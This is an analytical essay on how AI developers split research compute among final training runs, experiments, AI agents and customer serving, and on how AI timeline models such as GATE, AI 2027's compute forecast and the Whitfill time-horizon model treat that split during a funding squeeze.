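Most of any large cut in research compute has to come from experiments, because they use most of that compute. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Cancelling all of them would have reduced research compute by about 10% and left the company with no new models to sell. If it had protected those runs and cut research compute by a fifth, compute for experiments would have fallen by 22%. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final runs, so the same cut would have reduced its compute for experiments by 26%.

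A company that needs to save less computing power has more options, such as making its next final training run smaller, delaying it, or dropping its least promising experiments.

### What experiments are for

Researchers run experiments to find out which methods still work in a bigger model and to lower the risk that an expensive final run fails. Suppose a final run costs $500 million and has a 20% chance of failing. Spending $50 million on trials that reduce that chance to 5% would save $75 million on average, so the trials are worth running. For a $100 million final run, the same trials would save only $15 million, so a company that plans smaller final runs can justify fewer experiments.

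The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours of training and found that 82% went to development, which includes failed runs, comparisons of data mixtures and searches for good settings. Pre-training had the lowest development share, at 68.5%, while every stage of post-training was above 91%. Development took only about half for earlier models, whose simpler process centred on pre-training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which needs its own trials. The 82% leaves out synthetic data. If that is also counted as an experiment, as Denain and Wu do, development accounts for about 84% of estimated energy use.

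Small trials use little compute, but their results can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that better pre-training methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over three years, that compounds to 3.4-fold and 16-fold. A company that could run only small trials would underestimate some of its best ideas.

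As companies add computing power, they can run larger experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs each month. Each would take 1.3 days using the whole site, compared with 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's original training run.

### Why a final run is hard to shrink

Experiments are easier to cut than a large final training run, because a company can cancel one trial in a hundred and still learn from the other ninety-nine. A final run needs thousands of linked chips for months, and a company that stops one halfway has spent half the money and has only a partly trained model. Using fewer chips delays the model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took three to five and a half months to train. With half the chips, it would have taken six to eleven months, long enough for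 rivals to release better models.

The company has more freedom before the run starts, when it can plan a smaller model or delay the run. Because a run is concentrated in a few months, delaying it frees a larger share of chips during that time than its share of the year's compute. If OpenAI spread its $5 billion of research compute evenly over the year, GPT-4.5 took between a tenth and a half of what was available during its run. Delaying a run of that size would free those chips for a few months, though the company would have to find them again later.

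Researchers can quickly put such chips to other uses. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, across the reinforcement learning jobs the company analysed, chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in those jobs, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

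OpenAI made this change for security reasons, so it doesn't show which work the company would cut to save money. But it fits the ChinaTalk reader's remark that research teams always have more experiments waiting.

### GPT-5: a smaller run on a bigger budget

In 2025 OpenAI chose a smaller final training run even though its research budget was growing. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less compute in its final training run than its predecessor. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An even split of its 2025 compute bill would give a similar figure, $8 billion.

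Epoch AI's main explanation is that post-training had begun to give better returns. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training might match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

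OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and compute for the experiments this required, since each test takes more compute on a larger model. It also needed more high-quality training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

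Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the old trend. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $1.9 billion, about a fifth of the projected research budget. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger model.

If this explanation is right, commercial pressure led OpenAI to shrink the final run while it spent more on experiments. However, Epoch AI inferred the motives from outside the company, and OpenAI wasn't short of money. The case shows that a company can shrink a final run if it decides early enough, but it doesn't show what a company would cut if its research budget were falling.

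Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, companies could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and any further increase would then enlarge the whole run.

It is still unclear whether that happened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* described the model as the company's smartest yet, but there is no public figure for the training compute of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or Astra. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations each, probably less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges imply that GPT-4.5 used 0.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming 30% utilisation. The largest Claude models may have used much more.

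### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Cutting experiments would do little harm if researchers could compensate by choosing their trials more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly companies switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their basic equation is

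ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2 and pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use 2% more compute per employee. Researchers and compute can replace each other fairly well if σ is above 1, and not at all if it is zero.

In the first version, Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute alike and got a σ of 2.58. In the second, they divided a company's research compute by its training compute to count how many experiments near the size of its largest models it could run. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

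The versions give different results because they use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than pay. Companies kept paying for such experiments, and pay became a smaller share of research costs, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

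The difference matters a lot in a compute shortage. The table shows how research effort would change if compute and researchers counted equally at first and the company kept its final training runs the same size.

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the research compute, same researchers | −27% | −50% |
| Half the research compute, twice the researchers | +15% | −50% |

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

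They took the ratio of one third from reporting on OpenAI's 2024 spending, but Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that experiments cost about nine times as much as final runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. Such a change is plausible, because development at the Allen Institute grew from about the size of final runs to 4.6 times their size.

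The first estimate is also sensitive to the method. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. With data only from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should have made no difference, but it reversed the answer. This is a modest reason to think that researchers can't easily replace large experiments.

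If the second version is closer to the truth, a company can protect its experiments by making its final run smaller. If it cuts both its total research compute and the size of its planned final run by a fifth, each near-frontier experiment also needs a fifth less compute, so the company can run as many as before. OpenAI's choice of a smaller GPT-5 would have reduced the compute its experiments needed in the same way.

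No newer study has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

If a company already divides its research money sensibly, an input's share of spending shows roughly how much a small cut to it would reduce research effort. If experiments take 60% of a research budget that includes pay, cutting them by 5% should reduce research effort by about 3%. The effect of a deeper cut depends more on σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the one being cut.

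### AI agents compete for the same chips

AI agents can add research labour without new staff, but they need chips that could otherwise run experiments. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people until June 2026, but by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

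The agents have not visibly reduced the demand for experiments. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing fleet was also growing, so the agents may not have caused the increase. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other obstacles shrink. This would happen if agents produced ideas faster than the company could test them.

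It is hard to tell how much compute the agents take from other research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that the share of research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but doesn't give the starting or final share. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. On the more likely reading of Anthropic's figures, research by AI used 12% of that company's research compute in one week of July.

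If 12% is typical, agents already use about as much research compute as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024. That would leave about 78% for other experiments. If the agents' share doubled while the total stayed the same, those experiments would lose about 15% of their compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, leaves the best division between agents, experiments and training for future work.

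In a money shortage, researchers' use of AI agents would be easy to cut. A company can reduce it one request at a time, and the freed chips can serve customers immediately because the computation is the same. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million over the same period. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. The agents cost the company less than customer prices suggest, but if customers are waiting, the company gives up roughly that much revenue.

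### Can companies behind the leaders copy instead?

A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments than the leaders, because it can learn which ideas worked from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. It can also use a rival's model to generate training data. If copying saves many experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of research compute at these companies than at the leaders.

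MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share is 22.6% and OpenAI's is 9.6%. It also appears to have copied a great deal, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu mention weak evidence that Z.ai copied too, because its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. But GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

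Three companies are too few to answer the question, especially with estimates this uncertain. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai depends largely on its Hailuo video models. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 alone would have taken 24% of OpenAI's research compute, slightly more than MiniMax's total share.

In a fourth case, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, the final runs took 18% of chip-hours, which is more than OpenAI's share of spending but still a small minority. The institute is well behind the leading companies and used other models' outputs in training. However, it is a research organisation that publishes its methods, so it may run experiments for reasons a company wouldn't have.

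The share is also a poor test of copying, because a company that saves money by copying may spend it on other experiments and leave the share unchanged. A better test would compare how much research compute a leader and a follower need to reach the same performance.

Some evidence suggests that copying other developers helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that this fully makes up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Small models reproduce only part of a stronger model's ability. In one set of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while the version with 1.5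 billion scored 28.9%. A company that knew exactly what to copy would still need perhaps three months for its own final training run.

Followers can therefore cut experiments more than leaders can, because they can copy the leaders' methods. But if the leaders also cut experiments, there will be fewer new methods to copy.

### Which cut costs more, and when?

In the short run, dropping the least promising experiments probably slows progress the least. The next model uses methods that researchers have already tested, so it can still be released. Delaying the final training run reduces sales much sooner, because customers move to whichever company has the best model.

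Cutting experiments does more damage the longer the cut lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for pre-training threefold each year. Suppose progress is proportional to research effort, and a company cuts its experiments by a quarter. With the two values of σ above, and with compute and researchers again weighted equally, research effort falls by 13 to 25%. After one year, the company needs 15 to 32% more training compute to match the model it would have had without the cut. After four years, it needs 1.8 to 3 times as much.

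Cutting experiments may appear to save money in the first year. A quarter of OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost about $1.1 billion, while 15 to 32% more compute for its final training runs would have cost only $75 million to $160 million. But this comparison counts only what experiments save in training. It leaves out any new abilities they produce and assumes that the company can keep buying extra compute as the gap widens.

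By contrast, a company that postpones a final run loses sales in the meantime but keeps what it has learned. If experiments continue at full strength for three months and methods improve at the same threefold rate, the delayed run needs about a quarter less compute.

A company that expects funding to recover within a few months should trim experiments and agent use and finish the run it has started. If it expects the shortage to last for years, it should also plan smaller final runs, which reduces the computing power that large experiments need. The danger is that a company short of cash will keep cutting experiments because those cuts take the longest to hurt its sales.

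## How do existing timeline models treat the division?

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach given capabilities. Each needs an allocation rule, an assumption that sets how much computing power goes to each use. Of five prominent models, only Epoch AI's GATE calculates how to divide computing power, and it does so for the whole world economy, without modeling companies, investors or interest rates. The other four set the shares in advance, hold a ratio constant or take the amounts from a separate projection. In those four, a shortage of money can reduce total computing power, but customers and researchers don't compete for what is left.

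### Shares that follow a schedule

The approach began with a 2023 report that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. A new method that halves the operations needed for a given result therefore counts as a doubling. His central equation is

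Effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × operations per dollar × world spending on AI chips × share of the world's chips used for that run

The last term is an allocation rule that follows a schedule. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, people "wake up" to its economic potential, and the largest training run's share roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. A few years later, a single run uses about 10% of the world's AI computing power. The share used to run AI systems as software researchers also rises quickly, to about 20%.

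The rising share of compute for training has a large effect on the results. In Davidson's simplest calculation, AI that can do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. Better software, better chips and more spending together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so the 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. If the largest training run's share of compute can also rise tenfold, it would take about eight.

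Experiments appear in a different part of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, sets out production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and more of one can only partly make up for a lack of another. In software research, computing power for experiments replaces capital, so a shortage of it can hold back progress however many researchers there are.

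The number of AI workers matters too. By Davidson's best guess, if AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

With half of the tasks automated, output at least doubles and could rise eightfold, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. Davidson applies the same logic to research, so at that stage the number of chips running AI researchers can change research output by up to a factor of four.

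Funding does not directly affect these shares. The "wake-up" depends on what AI can automate, and the shares rise after it whether or not investors are willing to pay. Davidson says in a footnote that the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations. He says he modelled neither in detail because he only wanted a rough overall growth rate. A user could represent investors leaving after the wake-up by lowering the growth of total spending, but the model's schedule would still move chips towards training and research.

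AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, uses a more detailed schedule. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, divides the fleet of one leading company, modelled on OpenAI, among six uses:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
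| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The underlying equation is a multiplication:

Chips for one use = chips in the world × the company's share of them × the share for that use

Research experiments use 4% of an average fleet of 250,000 H100e in 2024, or 10,000 H100e. In the last quarter of 2027, they use 35% of a fleet of 15 million, or more than 5 million.

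In Dean's forecast, agents do much of the research work by 2027, so the company runs short of chips for experiments before it runs short of ideas. The share of chips used to run the agents stays at 6% because running more of them would leave too few chips to test what they propose. The share serving customers falls to 13% because the company keeps its best models for internal use, where they are worth more to it. Even so, the number of chips serving customers grows from about 75,000 to 2 million.

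Dean calls this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast", and some of the numbers don't match the explanations. To support the 40% share for training in 2024, Dean describes a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half. Together they use 650,000 chip-months, or 22% of what a fleet of 250,000 chips provides in a year. Dean also calculates monitoring as a twentieth of the combined share for customers and research agents. That gives about 1% for late 2027, but the table lists 4%.

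The schedule becomes harder to pay for over time because serving's share of the fleet shrinks. Without outside money, each dollar of serving compute has to bring in $3 when that share is 33% and $7.70 when it is 13%, before salaries and other costs. Dean forecasts enough revenue to cover compute in 2027, at $140 billion against $100 billion. If revenue were a third lower, it would not cover compute, and the company would have to find investors or change the division. The forecast has no rule for what the company would do.

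### Shares chosen by a planner

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI replaced the schedule with an imaginary planner who controls the world economy. The planner decides how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides effective compute between two uses at every moment:

Training + running AI workers ≤ total effective compute

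The aim is to maximise the sum, over all future years, of

e^(−(β − g) × t) × U(c)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and U is the benefit people get from it, which grows more slowly as they become richer. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth.

More training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, while more chips for running AI provide more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. The planner can also let a model work longer on a hard task:

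Capability = training compute × (extra compute per task)^(1/m)

Epoch AI sets m between 1 and 2, based on the 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson that also supplied the exchange rates between training and serving. If m is 2, using 100 times as much compute on a task has the same effect as training the model with ten times as much. The planner chooses the cheapest mix of the two within set limits.

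The division in GATE is therefore an output of the model, and it changes with conditions. If people cared less about the future, the planner should use more chips for running AI workers now and fewer for training better ones. A higher cost of capital moves a company in the same direction.

But the model leaves out the use of chips that a company short of money would most likely cut. GATE has no category for experiments. Software improves according to

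growth rate of software quality = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the quality already reached and I is the money spent on software research. θ sets how productive that money is, φ how quickly further improvements get harder, and λ how strongly progress responds to spending. Epoch AI chose total spending as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. The planner buys research with money, so experiments take no chips away from training or customers. Cutting research spending in a credit squeeze would therefore free no chips to serve customers.

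The planner also can't run out of outside funding. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete and to keep the calculation manageable. As a result, the model has no prices, wages or interest rates. A user can raise the discount rate to imitate a credit squeeze, but that represents all of humanity becoming less patient rather than a few companies losing their lenders.

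An optional setting divides research spending by a number above 1, which makes the planner undervalue research. It represents benefits that leak to rivals, and it could also stand in for scarce research money, though again without reallocating any chips. Another option makes the planner unsure how much AI will be able to automate, which delays investment. This is closer to a loss of investor confidence, but the doubt is about the technology, not whether a particular company can pay its bills.

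Another simplification fails when training compute stops growing. GATE treats training as one continuous run, so each year's training compute adds to everything that came before. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that budgets grow exponentially, so the latest additions dominate the total. If training compute quadruples every year, the last twelve months do account for 75% of the total. But if it then stays flat for three years, the last twelve months account for only 27%, and the model treats the largest run as 3.7 times a full year's training budget. A company that starts a new model from scratch can't count the compute from all its earlier runs toward that model.

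GATE's numbers are a poor guide to actual spending. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic in its announcement of *GATE* (2025). According to the model's documentation, the results depend on the user's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as future work.

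### Amounts that come from a separate projection

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, introduced a new model in December 2025 and described it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It distinguishes computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Its main equations are

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

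S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Throughput is how fast the company can run experiments, which depends on programming labour and chips. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find and is unrelated to the discount rate in GATE. Effective compute is S multiplied by training compute.

Experiments matter a great deal in this model. In most simulations, the majority of progress comes from software rather than bigger training runs. As AI takes over programming, further improvements in programming help less and less, because the supply of chips limits experiments.

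The model takes the number of chips for each use from projections of how the company's computing power will grow, rather than calculating it. The AI Futures Project expects this growth to slow at some point and lists limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment as possible causes. A shortage of money can therefore slow the growth of research compute, but no equation represents a company moving chips from research to serving customers.

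The model also takes the split of research chips between experiments and running AI researchers from the projections. A well-run company would divide these chips so that one more would add as much progress in either use. If a user lowers both amounts by the same percentage, that balance may no longer hold, in which case the model's estimate of the lost progress will be slightly too high.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Its model also uses a measure of progress from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The project has to guess whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. Earlier that year, METR's *A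 simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had criticised the project's December model for depending too heavily on this guess. According to METR, changing it alone can move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

### What happens to experiments when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, address a fall in the growth of spending directly. They count only research compute and leave out serving. C is the compute for training, E is the compute for experiments, and A is the quality of the methods. Their starting equations are

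Time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the model, experiments are the only input to better methods, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because chips plausibly limit progress more than labour does, and because it keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption also rules out runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of chips.

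After a period of steady growth, the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues put it at 0.454, based on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the methods stay the same while the model size varies. Ten times as much training compute then gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. For λ/β, the effect of experiments on methods, they quote an earlier estimate of 0.95.

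They then assume that training and experiments always grow at the same rate, which gives their main result:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

If the growth of research compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. If the model also includes human researchers and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

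Whitfill and colleagues applied the result to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their calculation, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come entirely from having less total computing power, because the ratio of experiments to training stays constant.

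In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out the error this causes. The error disappears if compute for training and experiments really does grow at the same rate, or if the share for experiments is about λ/β times the share for training. They find both conditions plausible. But the second would require final training runs to take about 51% of research compute, and OpenAI's took about a tenth in 2024, a figure they use elsewhere in the paper. Their result therefore depends on the first condition, and a company under financial pressure has good reason to grow the two at different rates.

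The table shows how much the division can matter if research compute stays 20% below the company's plan and final runs were due to take a tenth of that compute. It applies the equation above, without assuming equal growth, and gives the eventual loss compared with the original plan.

| How the company makes the cut | Final runs | Experiments | Effective compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
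| Both shrink equally | −20% | −20% | −35% | −18% |
| It protects final runs | 0% | −22% | −21% | −10% |
| It halves final runs | −50% | −17% | −58% | −33% |

The same saving can shorten the time horizon by a tenth or by a third, depending on where the company makes it. Protecting final runs looks best here because they use so little compute compared with experiments, yet the two matter almost equally in the equation. If the equation were right, OpenAI could have gained a lot in 2024 by moving chips from experiments to final runs. More likely, experiments are worth more than the equation implies, for example because a company can't train a much larger model successfully without them.

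The main result also fails if spending stops growing. It would then predict no progress, and if research compute fell, it would predict that AI gets worse. In the original equation for methods, however, methods keep improving as long as the company runs any experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods currently improve about 3.5-fold a year, though with a wide margin of error. If β is 1 and the compute for experiments stays flat, methods would still improve about 2.3-fold in the first year. The main result suits the case they studied, a slowdown in which compute keeps growing fast, but the original equations are better for an outright cut.

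Whitfill and colleagues also offer a web tool in which users can enter any path for compute. Someone studying a credit squeeze can enter a path for research compute that already accounts for chips moved to serving customers. Entering a company's total spending instead would assume that research's share never changes.

### Assumed and observed divisions

The next table compares the models' assumptions with the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Synthetic data and AI agents doing research count as experiments. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are shares of one company's compute.

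| Model or company | Final training runs | Experiments | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, after the wake-up | about 10% of the world's chips, for one run | about 20% of the world's chips for AI researchers; other experiments separate | the wider economy's use of AI |
| GATE | chosen by the planner | no chips | chosen by the planner |
| Dean, 2024 | 40% | 25% | 33% |
| Dean, 2026 | 40% | 30% | 28% |
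| Dean, late 2027 | 20% | 63% | 13% |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | from a projection | from a projection | does not compete with research |
| Whitfill and colleagues | constant share of research | constant share of research | left out |
| OpenAI, 2024 (observed) | 7% | 67% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (observed, weak evidence) | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (observed) | – | – | 40% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 (observed) | – | – | 27–33% |

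Dean's split between research and customers is close to the observed one. It gives customers 33% for 2024, compared with an estimated 26% at OpenAI, and 28% for 2026, which is within the range for Anthropic. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the world's total stock of computing power at the end of 2025 was also close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 16 million.

The estimates differ much more on how the research budget is split. Training runs take 62% of research compute in Dean's figures for 2024, against about 10% in Epoch AI's estimate. Much of the gap could come from definitions, since Epoch AI counts training a model that is never released as an experiment, while Dean's "training runs" could include it. The difference still matters when compute is short, because a reader of Dean's table would expect most of a company's savings to come from big training runs rather than experiments.

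Dean also expected less use of AI agents than Anthropic reports. Dean's figure for 2026 is 4% of all compute. At Anthropic, AI-driven research probably took 12% of research compute in one week of July 2026, which is roughly 8 to 9% of all its compute. Companies can easily stop agents to free compute for customers, so an error in the agents' share would affect how quickly research can shrink in a model.

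Davidson's shares are fractions of the whole world's computing power, so they are hard to compare with a company's. If GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, it used about 0.5 to 1.2% of the 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that Dean estimates existed at the end of 2024. A run using 10% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have needed 1.6 million H100e, nearly OpenAI's entire fleet. Even in AI 2027, the largest training effort uses only about 5% of the world's chips.

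The observed shares don't support a single constant either. Serving's share of compute probably rose at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, and it appears to have fallen at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026. The steady decline in Dean's scenario fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, but the causes differ. Dean's company holds its best models back from customers, whereas Anthropic was selling its models as fast as it could and earning far more from each dollar it spent on serving.

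### How large the error could be

Assuming constant shares causes little error in a mild squeeze. When the hypothetical company described earlier lost its investors but kept its customers, it cut research by less than 4%, so a model that held research at 70% of the fleet would be wrong by about that much.

The error grows when customers leave as well. In the worst case, with no investors, no savings and lower demand, the company sublet more than half of its fleet and kept chips worth $4.4 billion. A constant 70% would give research $3.1 billion of that, but the company could afford only $1.85 billion, so the model would overstate research compute by two thirds. If demand fell while the company still had savings, the model would understate research compute instead.

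METR favors simpler models, arguing that extra detail can make a forecast more sensitive to its assumptions, more likely to fit noise and harder to understand. A rule for dividing chips adds assumptions about margins, savings and demand, which nobody can measure well. One guess about time horizons can shift a forecast date by 21 years, so a better rule will hardly make the date more reliable. It could still improve an estimate of how much a credit squeeze would change that date. The estimate compares model runs with and without the squeeze. Both use the same guess about time horizons, so part of that uncertainty cancels out, but an error in how chips are divided affects only the run with the squeeze.

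## How should a timeline model represent the choice?

Suppose a company has, or plans to have, 100 units of computing power, half for serving customers and half for research. If it ends up with only 70 units, research could get anywhere from 20 to 50, depending on how the company divides them.

The choice also affects whether the company can pay its bills. Suppose each unit costs $1 billion a year, each unit used for serving earns $2 billion a year, and salaries and other costs come to $20 billion a year. A company with 70 units then needs $90 billion a year to cover its costs.

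| What the company does | Serving | Research | Revenue | Money needed from investors or savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares constant | 35 | 35 | $70 billion | $20 billion |
| Protects customers | 50 | 20 | $100 billion | none |
| Protects research | 20 | 50 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Gives research the spare chips after demand halves | 25 | 45 | $50 billion | $40 billion |

Without outside money or savings, this company must use at least 45 units for serving, so research can have at most 25. A model with constant shares would put research at 35 units in every case.

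### A workable rule

A better allocation rule starts with the company's money and works towards research. For each period, preferably a quarter, the model needs these quantities:

- C, the cost of the compute fleet
- O, all other costs
- M, the money available from investors, lenders and savings
- ρ, the revenue from each dollar of serving compute
- D, the serving compute that would satisfy all paying customers

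The model can then divide the fleet in six steps.

1. **Budget.** If the company spends V on serving, it has ρ × V + M − O to pay for its fleet.
2. **Floor on serving.** To pay the whole bill, V must be at least (C + O − M) ÷ ρ. This is the limit derived earlier for a company without investors, with outside money added.
3. **Ceiling on serving.** V can't usefully exceed D, because nobody would buy the extra answers.
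4. **Serving and research.** The company keeps its usual amount of serving if that lies between the floor and the ceiling. Otherwise it moves to the nearer limit. Research gets the remaining chips.
5. **Giving up chips.** If the floor is above the ceiling, the company can't sell enough to pay for its fleet. It serves D and gives up chips that cost (C + O − M − ρ × D) ÷ q, where q is the share of a chip's cost that it saves or recovers. If it can cancel the contract, q is 1. If it sublets at half price, q is 0.5.
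6. **Final runs and experiments.** The company divides its research compute between the two.

The next table applies the first five steps to the same company, which at first has 100 units and gets $20 billion a year from investors.

| Situation | Fleet | Serving | Research | Research with constant shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Investors leave, and more customers are waiting | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
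| Demand falls by 10%, and investors or savings cover the gap | 100 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Investors leave and demand falls by 10%, with no savings | 70 | 45 | 25 | 35 |

In the last row, the company gives up 30 units by cancelling contracts. If it could only sublet units at half price, it would have to give up 60. It has only 55 that aren't serving customers, so it would run out of money even if it stopped all research. The terms of its contracts therefore matter as much as the fall in demand.

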